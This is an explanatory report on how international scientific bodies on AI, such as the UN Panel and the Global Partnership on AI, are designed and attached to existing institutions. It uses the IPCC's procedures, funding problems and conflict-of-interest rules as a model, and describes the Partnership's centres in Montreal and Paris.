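# How international scientific bodies on AI are designed, and how they relate to existing research institutions

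## What these bodies do and the choices their founders face

An international scientific body on AI is a group that several governments set up or endorse so they can rely on the same expert knowledge about artificial intelligence. It usually consists of dozens of experts, who keep their posts elsewhere, and a secretariat of permanent staff who organise and fund the work and often help draft it. Governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, and several more have followed. One of the newest, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), first met in March 2026. The usual model for these bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988 to review climate research for governments.

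A new body of this kind starts with almost no expertise. The people who understand AI already work in universities, public institutes and, to an unusual degree, private companies. Founders therefore have to decide what to borrow from these institutions and on what terms. They might borrow a professor's spare time, an office, drafting staff or a respected name.

### Three different jobs

Proposals for international AI bodies often conflate three jobs that need quite different organisations. An assessment body reviews and summarises existing research for governments but does no new research. A coordination body helps national institutes or governments share methods, tests or plans. A laboratory employs scientists to do new research. Supporters of a laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics organisation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*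 (2024) makes the economic case that states could share the cost of a computing cluster that universities, and even some countries, could not afford alone.

The bodies in the sections below assess or coordinate, and none of them is a laboratory, which affects their dealings with universities and companies. A laboratory has to recruit researchers from other employers and obtain access to companies' models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies both as obstacles to an international project on AI safety. An assessment body can let its experts keep their existing jobs, which is far cheaper but means that every expert has an outside employer and often an outside funder.

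Some of these jobs overlap. The Global Partnership carried out some research, and Ho and colleagues thought that an assessment commission and a safety laboratory would make an obvious pair. Assessment may itself be two jobs. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates summing up the evidence from getting scientists to agree on what it means. He rates the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government first commissioned, as the best summary available, but argues that it can only record existing agreement, because producing new agreement takes repeated argument among many more people.

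### Five ways to attach a body to existing institutions

Founders have used or proposed five arrangements:

- Recruit academics in a personal capacity, so that they speak for themselves and not for their employers. The UN Panel's forty experts serve on these terms.
- House staff in an institute. The IPCC's technical support units, small teams that governments pay for and that each support one group of authors, usually sit in research institutes.
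- Fund a dedicated centre inside an institute. The Global Partnership relied on centres in Montreal and Paris.
- Link national institutes in a network. In 2024 governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies whose early work *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes.
- Let an existing academic organisation do the job. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take charge of building scientific consensus on AI policy.

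Founders can combine these. The Safety Report has an academic chair and a government staff, for instance.

Each arrangement creates a different dependence. Recruiting experts individually costs little, but their time is scarce. Scientists and officials in biodiversity policy told Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013, *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*) that hours spent on such work compete with the peer-reviewed papers on which academic careers depend. A body that houses its staff in an institute gains colleagues and payroll support, but also puts the institute close to the drafting.

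Handing the whole job to an existing conference does not avoid the problem either. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and has a standing among AI scientists that no ministry could match. But Bommasani concedes that it depends heavily on industry money and that industry is also represented in its leadership. He thinks the conference can manage this in much the same way it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic, because a conference can reassign a paper to another reviewer more easily than it can replace its funders.

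The same difficulty arises when founders look for a host, an existing institution to house a body's staff or leadership. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered three candidates to host a yearly report on advanced AI, none of which was strong on every count. The network of safety institutes was the natural successor to the British effort but had an uncertain future. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had done similar work well but left out much of the world. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, was less entangled in geopolitics but had weaker funding.

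### Credibility, legitimacy and usefulness

Most writing on the subject explains this pattern with a scheme from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which studied how research on water, farming, weather and fisheries reached decision makers. Information is credible if its audience finds it scientifically sound, legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account, and salient, or useful, if it bears on a choice somebody faces and arrives in time. All three are judgements that people make about a body, so scientists and governments can disagree about the same report. For an international assessment, credibility depends largely on scientists' opinion, while legitimacy depends above all on governments.

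Cash and colleagues claim that a body needs enough of all three, because a serious lack of one can undermine the others. Their example of a lack of usefulness is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. It addressed questions of little interest to its main audience, the states in the UN biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy when participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved.

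The remedies available to founders conflict with each other. If a body lets officials help choose its questions, its answers become more useful, but people grow more suspicious that politics has shaped them. If it excludes officials, scientists may trust it more, but its authors can drift towards questions that no government is asking. Keeping out critics and unconventional experts may protect scientific standards, but it looks unfair to those excluded. Widening the membership is the obvious remedy for that, but it can shift the subject away from what a particular audience needed to know.

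Sarkki and colleagues studied these tensions in practice and found one that bears directly on AI, between answering quickly and checking thoroughly. Their evidence is thin, consisting of two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all about biodiversity, so it shows that the tension exists but not how large it is. The tension is likely to be worse in AI. Pouget and colleagues point out that important work on advanced systems often appears outside peer review, and that companies hold much of the newest data and have commercial reasons to choose what they share. An assessment that waits for peer-reviewed papers will be late, and one that relies on company data must take much of it on trust. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the work between a slow, broad UN report with governments closely involved and a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, led by independent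 scientists.

Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, argue that the scheme mostly reflects how scientists see the matter. After more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector, they proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. The list omits fairness of process, perhaps because an official choosing a pipe or a drainage plan has less reason to ask which countries wrote a study than a diplomat does when rival states are arguing over AI. Their emphasis on timing applies better to international AI bodies.

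### Independence, capture, conflict of interest and bias

These bodies need independence from states, companies, donors and their own hosts. States may want a finding softened. Companies employ many of the leading researchers and will be affected by any regulation that follows. Donors can steer the work by earmarking money for a stated purpose. The host's influence is the easiest to overlook. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for mandates as donor money shrinks, and that governments therefore wanted to insulate the new panel from the UN itself.

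Capture means steering a body towards the interests of a company, state, donor or school of thought that it should be independent of. It can happen without anyone behaving badly. If every member of a panel trained in the same research tradition, that tradition may determine the findings even though no member stands to gain financially.

Conflicts of interest, by contrast, concern individuals. The IPCC's policy (2024) defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The same policy defines bias as a strongly held point of view on the question at issue.

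An expert can have a conflict of interest without being biased, and vice versa. Suppose Dr Lindqvist and Professor Okoro sit on a panel that has to judge whether outside testing makes AI systems safer. Dr Lindqvist has a conflict because she owns a tenth of a company that sells such tests, and a favourable finding would make her richer, but she has never formed a view on whether the tests work. Professor Okoro is biased because he has argued in print for ten years that they are worthless, but he would earn nothing from being proved right.

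Lindqvist's conflict of interest and Okoro's bias call for different treatment. Lindqvist can sell her stake or accept recusal, which means withdrawing from the discussions and decisions that her interest touches. Okoro doesn't need to withdraw, but the IPCC's remedy for bias is balance, so the panel should also seat someone who believes in the tests. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025), which governs expert committees in the United States, takes a similar approach but also requires members with strong views to be open to changing them. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global association of science academies, is more doubtful that anyone can police bias centrally. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* has panel members sign a statement about conflicts that leaves out bias as too subjective to judge. The policy relies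 on the nominating academies to consider whether a candidate's past positions raise doubts.

Real cases are harder to judge than those of Lindqvist and Okoro. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy includes professional interests in its definition, but later describes a conflict as the chance of a direct and material gain. A professor whose institute would attract more grants if a report took a certain risk seriously falls somewhere between the two descriptions. The policy also covers only current interests, so a pending job application counts but the possibility of applying one day does not. That is a sizeable gap in a field where researchers move easily between universities and AI companies, though it is hard to see how a rule could close it without excluding many candidates.

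### From an "IPCC for AI" to the UN proposal

The idea of modeling an AI body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is older than ChatGPT. Nicolas Miailhe called for an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018. In March 2023, Martin Rees, Shivaji Sondhi and Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan urged the G20 group of large economies to set up a panel on technological change in general. According to a proposal for a Global AI Observatory in the magazine Noema, an AI version of the IPCC had been under discussion for years and would have to work much faster than the original.

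In July 2023, Ho and colleagues gave the discussion a clearer structure by describing four possible institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI to assess the most advanced systems, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to the technology, and the safety laboratory. The group of eleven came from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report. They judged the commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it would succeed. One reason was that there was little research to assess. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and nothing comparable existed on the risks of advanced AI. The other was that political interests could sway the commission if governments nominated its experts, as they do for the IPCC, because AI had no settled discipline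 like climate science to hold those interests in check. Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the pace of change. They left open whether to build new institutions or adapt old ones.

Prominent figures from the AI industry soon joined the calls for an independent assessment of AI, which would cover their own industry. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, a Financial Times article by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, called for an independent scientific consensus on what AI systems can do and what is coming. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published on 27 October 2023, set out design principles for such a body. The proposal's signatories included Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind; Schmidt, who had run Google; and Dario Amodei, who headed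 the AI company Anthropic.

CEI, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, opposed the plan in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. It predicted groupthink and an artificial consensus, and accused the IPCC of exaggerating climate dangers. Pouget and colleagues report the opposite complaint, that the IPCC has sounded too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Both complaints are about how the need for agreement affects a body's findings.

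The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024) made a scientific panel its first recommendation. The panel would start with 30 to 50 unpaid experts serving in a personal capacity, some nominated by states and some by themselves. They would write a yearly report, quarterly digests on beneficial uses, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The panel would draw staff from UN agencies, work with networks of academic partners, and build on existing work by the OECD, the Global Partnership and the Safety Report, but would not necessarily do its own research. The advisory body hoped the panel would encourage more research in public institutions, because it worried that financial interests were steering a field that had moved into private companies.

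It listed the IPCC among its precedents but advised against copying any of them directly. On this point it differed from Pouget and colleagues, who had warned a month earlier that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN might produce diluted findings on risk and still leave governments uncommitted to them. The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025.

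## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the model

The IPCC finished its sixth assessment of climate research in March 2023 and is now working on the seventh. Three working groups of scientists write the main reports, on the physical climate, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. A shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings. Governments control the start and end of this process, while scientists control most of the work in between.

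### From the outline to the approved summary

A cycle starts when governments elect the bureau, the group of scientists who will lead it. In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) divides the later work, and the power to change it, as follows:

| Step | Who does the work | What governments can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Experts whom the bureau picks write a draft | Scope, chapter headings, timetable and budget |
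| Choice of authors | The bureau selects them | The list of nominees, but not the final choice |
| First draft | Authors write and outside experts comment | Nothing; governments receive a copy for information |
| Second draft | Authors revise; experts and governments comment | Nothing directly; they can request changes, and authors decide |
| Chapters | Governments accept them as a whole | Very little beyond what consistency with the summary requires |
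| Summary for Policymakers | Working-group co-chairs draft it; governments approve it line by line | Any sentence, if the result still fits the chapters |

The outline gives governments their first chance to keep a subject out. *Governmental Approval* reports that some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in part because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Authors still have a lot of freedom in how they treat each heading.

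Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau can add people whose publications it knows. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of regions, with at least one author and normally two or more from developing countries. According to Hicks and Ward, 209 lead authors wrote Working Group I's report for the fifth assessment, with help from over 600 contributing authors. The lead authors and the report's 50 review editors came from 39 countries.

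Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second, and each government must send a single combined set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have taken the substantive comments seriously. They also advise authors on how to handle controversial issues (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see how the authors responded to governments' requests.

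Governments approve the summary line by line but accept the chapters without discussing them in that detail, and the cover of the full report must state this. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, but authors may have to alter a chapter to match wording that governments have agreed for the summary. They must list any such changes in writing.

*Politics of Approval* describes the approval session as the point where the political struggle is most visible, although governments try to shape the text from the bureau election onward. Authors advise the session on whether new wording still fits the chapters. This protects the summary fairly well against false statements but much less against omissions, because a summary can lose a true and important sentence and still be consistent with the chapters.

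### Staff and time on loan

Very little of this work appears in the IPCC's own accounts. The secretariat has its offices at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in Geneva. The WMO pays the salary of the IPCC's Secretary, and the UN Environment Programme pays the deputy's.

Technical support units do much of the daily work for the authors, such as organising meetings and handling review comments. The IPCC's budget paper (2025) lists the units' hosts for the first half of 2025. China and France hosted staff for Working Group I, the Netherlands and Singapore for Working Group II, and Malaysia, Germany and the United States for Working Group III. Japan and Pakistan hosted staff for a separate task force on how countries count their emissions.

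The unit in Japan is based at the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies, a research institute near Tokyo. During the fifth assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research housed the unit for Working Group III while its chief economist, Ottmar Edenhofer, co-chaired the group. The Potsdam Institute therefore had an unusually central role in an assessment of its own field.

Support units are expensive. Japan paid CHF 990,930 for its unit in 2024, equal to nearly a fifth of what all donors gave to the IPCC's general funds that year. Some hosts need outside help. The IPCC's 2025 budget included CHF 904,508 that Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had earmarked for the Malaysian unit. The IPCC can also lose in-kind support. For 2026 it had to budget CHF 300,000 for administrative services that the WMO had previously provided free.

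The authors' employers probably contribute the most. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that the IPCC pays authors nothing and that they each volunteer hundreds of hours. If that report's 209 lead authors had each given 300 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 63,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work. The IPCC spends most of its own money helping people from developing countries and economies in transition attend meetings, at a standard CHF 4,000 per journey. Other participants also depend on their governments or employers for travel.

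### The glacier error and the conflict-of-interest policy

In 2007 the IPCC's report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. The report took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. When the error became widely known in early 2010, the IPCC expressed regret. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

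The Council published its review at the end of August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall but found that the authors had not properly considered some review comments on the glacier passage. It recommended stronger review editors and a standing executive committee. It also pointed out that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders, authors or support unit staff.

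The glacier error came from poor sourcing and weak review, so a disclosure form would not have caught it. The remedies were a protocol for investigating alleged errors and the changes to review and approval that governments agreed in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). The conflict-of-interest policy dealt with the wider loss of trust. Governments adopted it in May 2011 and added the form and the committee in November. The task group behind it borrowed heavily from national scientific advisory bodies. An IPCC background paper explains that these bodies all had participants disclose their interests, which staff or fellow scientists then evaluated.

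The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers the bureau, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the support units. It does not cover contributing authors, outside reviewers or the government delegates who approve the summary. Each person covered fills in a form before starting and reports changes every year. The bureau of the relevant working group checks the authors' forms. A standing committee checks bureau candidates' forms and handles the harder cases. Its members are the IPCC's own elected leaders and two legal experts, one from the WMO and one from the UN Environment Programme.

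The conflict-of-interest forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the cycle. If a candidate for the bureau cannot resolve a conflict by selling the interest or by recusal, they cannot stand for election. An author in the same position normally has to leave, but the committee can make an exception if the author's contribution is unique and the conflict won't harm the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

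In the policy's first years, the committee found no conflicts of interest. According to a review by the IPCC (2016), all 45 members of the bureau and the task force's own bureau submitted forms, and the committee cleared them all. It also cleared the candidates in the 2015 elections, 87 of whom had submitted forms before the meeting. But many forms contained little except the word "No", and the committee sometimes had to check candidates' CVs. The committee had very limited information, according to the review, so its findings are weak evidence that no conflicts existed. The IPCC has since replaced the three broad questions with a longer form with separate questions about employment, research support, investments and patents.

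The committee worried more about governments than about companies. Some bureau members also negotiated for their countries at the UN climate talks, and the committee advised them to keep the two roles apart. It also advised the secretariat to seat the IPCC's leaders away from their national delegations at approval sessions.

### A shortage of money and of agreement

In 2025 the IPCC's trust fund spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million, which reduced its balance from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026). Contributions are voluntary, and the United States had been by far the largest donor. It had provided about 30 per cent of all general contributions since 1989, and CHF 1.4 million of the CHF 5.3 million received in 2024. It paid nothing in the first half of 2025, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) describes the budget as under heavy pressure since the American withdrawal.

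The IPCC secretariat expected normal operations to cost CHF 8.8 million in 2026 and CHF 9.8 million in 2027. If contributions stayed at the 2025 level, its fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the seventh assessment was complete. Holding every meeting online from 2027 and giving up translation and printing would keep the fund solvent. By the climate talks in Bonn in mid-2026, the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget, according to PINA (2026), a Pacific news service.

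The consensus rule posed the most immediate danger, since the fund still had money. Governments have disagreed for nearly three years about when the three main reports should appear. As Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three by 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of global progress. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya wanted more time, citing scientific rigour and wider participation. The four options that Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* differ by only ten months, with the last of the three reports due between September 2028 and July 2029.

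The dispute spread to the budget because some governments objected to spending plans that favoured one timetable. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without agreement on the budget or, for the sixth time in a row, the timetable. It left what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". Scientists working on the reports then warned about money and delays in an open letter, as Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*. A Chilean delegate wrote that without a budget by the end of December, the secretariat could not have used even the money it already had.

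On 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC chair, had said in the spring that he felt no "existential angst" about money. By December he was calling the situation "existential" and the deal a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, said work could continue "but under very difficult conditions".

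The online talks also showed that meeting remotely, though it saves money, can exclude countries with unreliable electricity and internet connections. More than 30 African countries had warned about these problems beforehand, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had been able to take part.

### Whether consensus makes the findings cautious

The need for agreement could make the IPCC understate bad news, either because scientists hold back to agree with each other or because governments weaken the text afterwards.

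*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compares earlier projections with later observations and concludes that scientists had underestimated several important changes, especially in the IPCC's reports on physical science. It attributes this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic claim feel riskier to a scientist than a mild one. If this is right, excluding governments would not prevent such underestimates, and a panel of independent AI scientists could make them too.

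Sea level is the best example of the IPCC understating change. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea was rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, against an IPCC best estimate of 2.0. It also found that temperatures had risen much as the IPCC projected, which is evidence against a general tendency to understate.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) gives more evidence against such a habit. It examined 17 projections of warming published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC assessments. Ten matched what happened, or 14 after correction for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's 1990 report projected too much warming. The study mostly tests climate models, so it is weaker evidence about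 how committees word their conclusions. The glacier error was also an exaggeration, and it survived two rounds of review.

The evidence about governments is mostly about material they removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation in the fifth assessment, complained in an open letter in 2014 that governments had removed about three-quarters of the summary's section on the subject. At the same session, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material remained in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

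Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) take a kinder view in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They followed summaries through successive drafts and found that approval sessions tended to make them longer. Several of the researchers had helped to run Working Group II, so they knew the process well and had some stake in it. Their finding is compatible with Stavins's complaint, because a summary can grow overall while losing its most awkward paragraphs.

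The criticism that the IPCC is too cautious is therefore justified in two respects. Governments remove material that suggests who ought to act or pay, and scientists tend to understate changes they do not yet understand well, such as the loss of ice sheets. The criticism does not hold for the IPCC's central projections of warming, but that offers little reassurance about an assessment of advanced AI, because many of the most serious risks are poorly understood and there is no long series of measurements against which to check experts' judgments.

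### What transfers badly to AI

The most obvious problem is the length of the cycle. Governments elected the current bureau in July 2023, and the first of its three main reports will not appear before the spring of 2028. Most of the delay comes from negotiating outlines, choosing hundreds of authors and drafting at great length, and an AI body could do less of all three. Review accounts for little of the delay, since the two rounds on the main text could take as little as fourteen weeks, which is short enough for a yearly report.

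The IPCC has a quicker format, the Technical Paper, which the bureau can finish without sending it to a plenary. Each of the paper's two reviews can be as short as four weeks. But a Technical Paper may only use material from earlier IPCC reports, and an AI body would need a fast way to take in new evidence. It would also need to change its rules quickly, and the IPCC is a poor model for that. In March 2026 governments postponed a review of IPCC procedures that they are supposed to hold every five years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

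Evidence held by companies is harder to accommodate. IPCC authors may use unpublished material, but reviewers must be able to see it on request. Suppose an AI company offered an assessment body confidential results from tests of an unreleased model. Under the IPCC's rules, the company would have to let reviewers in many countries read them. If it refused, the authors could either omit the results, so that their report lagged behind what the company knew, or cite results that almost nobody outside the company could check.

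The IPCC's rules on authors would also be harder to apply to AI. The IPCC can make an exception for an author who has an unresolvable conflict of interest but a unique contribution to make. This can stay rare in climate science because universities and public institutes employ most of the experts. An AI body might need the exception constantly, because so many leading researchers work for AI companies. Relying on employers to donate staff time would also favour company researchers, since companies can afford it more easily than universities and have more to gain from having their staff as authors.

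Finally, the IPCC depends on more agreement about methods than AI research has. Its authors use fixed terms to show how sure they are of a finding, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. This works well for global temperature, which several groups measure independently with methods that others accept. AI researchers often disagree about whether a test measures the ability it is meant to. Authors could report this as low agreement, but a government or company that disliked a finding would then have an easy argument for weakening or dropping the sentence. Exempting the chapters from line-by-line approval, as the IPCC does, would at least keep the authors' own account of the disagreement in print.

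## The Global Partnership on AI and its centres in Montreal and Paris

Canada and France were the first governments to try to create an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, but the body that opened in 2020, the Global Partnership on AI, instead brought governments and experts together to run practical projects. It relied on support centres in Montreal and Paris.

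### From a panel to a partnership

President Emmanuel Macron proposed the panel in March 2018 while presenting France's AI strategy, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. In June, the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an international study group that would become a global reference point for research on AI issues. That December, the Prime Minister of Canada released a mandate under which the panel would write reports and assessments, at its members' request, to guide AI policy. The founders modelled the panel on the IPCC, as Simonite reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020).

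By May 2019 six other countries and the European Union had expressed interest. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) described a plan that included a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly conference of experts. That August, the Nature article *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) urged governments to support the group and shield it from undue influence.

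The United States was at first the only G7 country that refused to join the partnership. Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* quotes Lynne Parker, then the deputy chief technology officer at the White House, who feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and hold back AI development. The White House changed its mind in May 2020 and presented the partnership as a check on China. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), the White House's chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, said American officials had worked hard to make clear that the partnership would "not be a standard-setting or policymaking body".

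The founders therefore gave up the panel's role in guiding policy. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the partnership works on applying AI and putting existing principles into practice. It does not develop high-level policy or work on national defence.

The original name was also dropped. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes this to the Trump administration's wish to avoid association with the climate panel. However, the Government of Canada (2019) was already using the new name in September 2019, eight months before the United States joined, which complicates that account. Canada and France may have changed the name to persuade the United States to join.

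The terms of reference keep one element of the first plan, a commitment to assess scientific, technical and socio-economic information on AI's effects, in wording that closely follows the IPCC's principles. But the yearly report they require is mainly a summary of the partnership's own projects, with an overview of developments in AI. No part of the partnership was responsible for reviewing a whole field's published research, a task IPCC authors perform.

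### How governments and experts shared control

The partnership opened in June 2020 with fifteen members, including the European Union, India and the United States. Its best-known recruit was Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the working group on responsible AI, according to the Science|Business article *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. Under the rules as members revised them in 2022, four bodies shared the decisions:

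| Body | Who sat on it | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | A minister or deputy minister from each member | New members, yearly themes and new support centres |
| Executive Council | An official from each member | Experts' appointments, projects and the budget |
| Steering committee | Six government representatives and six experts | The draft work plan, and which experts joined which group |
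| Expert working groups | Experts whom the steering committee assigned | Project proposals and the content of reports |

The experts were unpaid and served as individuals for three-year terms. Each government could nominate up to three experts, and other experts could nominate themselves. By March 2024 there were about 150 experts.

Every project started as a proposal from a working group. The steering committee combined the proposals into a yearly work plan, which the Executive Council approved. At least three experts led each project, and all of them had to agree to the final report, which had to make clear whose views it expressed. Governments controlled the choice of subjects and could comment on drafts, but they had no vote on the text, unlike in the IPCC, where they approve reports line by line.

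The experts also had some power over the work plan. A contested decision in the steering committee needed a two-thirds majority. With all twelve seats filled, that meant eight votes, so the six governments needed votes from at least two experts. The Executive Council, which consisted only of governments, could still reject the plan.

The OECD hosted the secretariat, which organised the governments' meetings and had to stay out of the substance of the experts' work. Support centres with separate staff assisted the experts. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, is a non-profit with its own board and staff, and it supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre is part of Inria, France's national institute for computing research. It supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). In December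 2023 members agreed to a third centre, for work on generative AI, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo.

The centres resembled the IPCC's technical support units. Those units move when new scientists take over a working group, whereas the partnership's centres stayed in its two founding countries, Canada and France, for its first three years.

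Experts had to declare that they had no conflicts of interest and to withdraw from decisions in which they had a personal stake. The terms of reference made the secretariat and the centres responsible for enforcing these rules, but set no similar rules for the centres' own boards. In 2023–24 the chair of CEIMIA's board led AI policy at Amazon Web Services, a large seller of AI services. Nothing in CEIMIA's activity reports suggests that this affected a project, though such an effect would probably not be reported there.

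### Who paid

Members were supposed to fund the secretariat in equal shares, but the contributions were voluntary. The centres received nothing from that budget and had to find their own money.

Canada promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years. Quebec had already given C$5 million to Montréal International, the city's investment agency, to create or attract an AI organisation. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a payment of C$8.8 million to the agency to set up an international AI organisation in Montreal between July 2020 and September 2025. The entry doesn't name CEIMIA, but the purpose and dates match. If this is the promised funding, Ottawa spent about C$1.7 million a year. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025) describes the centres in Paris and Tokyo as separately funded but gives no amounts.

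Other governments paid for individual projects. By March 2025 CEIMIA counted about C$4 million in start-up funding for projects and C$8.1 million in further support. The British government was the largest outside funder, giving C$5.7 million for work on data justice, data trusts and an energy database. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a demonstration of technology that lets organisations analyse data while protecting privacy.

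These payments qualify one of Brookings' main criticisms, that the centres complicated funding because governments find it nearly impossible to give each other money. CEIMIA could accept British and Singaporean money because it was a non-profit organisation rather than a ministry. But the money was earmarked, so it did little for subjects without a sponsor, and any member could block a significant outside contribution to a project by objecting.

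The host governments wanted national benefits in return. In its 2019 announcement, Canada also gave the centre the task of studying how the country could get better at commercialising and adopting AI. One of CEIMIA's five strategic goals was to promote AI from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and it measured its success partly by the share of projects with a Canadian partner, which was 86 per cent in 2024–25.

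The longer-term figure is less reliable. CEIMIA's report for the year to March 2024 put the share at 56 per cent, and its next report put it at 78 per cent for the whole period since 2021. One year's projects could hardly have raised the average that much, so CEIMIA probably changed how it counted.

### A project on government data

Among its projects, CEIMIA supported one on governments as suppliers of data for AI. Public agencies hold a great deal of data that AI developers could use, but uncertain law, incompatible technology and isolated databases make it hard to share. The subject fell to the data governance group, and under the partnership's rules the project had to be in the yearly work plan before it could begin.

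In the first phase, the project team mapped what data governments held, how they shared it and what stopped them from sharing it. In the second, it turned these findings into a roadmap for agencies, from a first evaluation of their data to a permanent system for managing access. The roadmap includes checklists, templates for case studies, and annexes on law and technical standards.

Three public bodies tried out the roadmap: the Nigerian state of Jigawa, Türkiye's digital transformation office and Uruguay's e-government agency. Each used it for a different application of AI, and the team revised it in response. CEIMIA listed the published version among its main results for 2024–25 and planned an online edition for later in 2025.

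The pilots show that officials were willing to test the roadmap and that it could be adapted to quite different administrations, but not that anyone kept using it. CEIMIA's account doesn't mention any government that changed its rules or released more data as a result. Nigeria and Uruguay don't belong to the partnership, so two of the three governments that tested the roadmap had no vote on whether to commission it.

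The energy database, Weave, had clearer results. CEIMIA and the Centre for AI and Climate built it to make electricity data easier for researchers to use. It holds more than two billion rows of smart-meter readings from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. A government wanted Weave enough to pay for it, and people could use it without changing any rules, which may explain why its results were clearer.

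CEIMIA counted 87 project outputs between 2021 and March 2025, and more than 60 organisations that had tested or adopted one. The second figure is weak evidence of lasting use because it would count an agency that ran a single trial the same as one that permanently changed its practice.

### Criticism and defence of the design

Brookings argues that the partnership suffered from its structure, its budget and its confused purpose. Because the Montreal and Paris centres organised all the substantive work, other members felt the two founders were in control. Institutes elsewhere had no clear way to contribute. The 2022 rules did allow national AI institutes to support particular projects, but only with the Executive Council's approval and under procedures it had not yet written.

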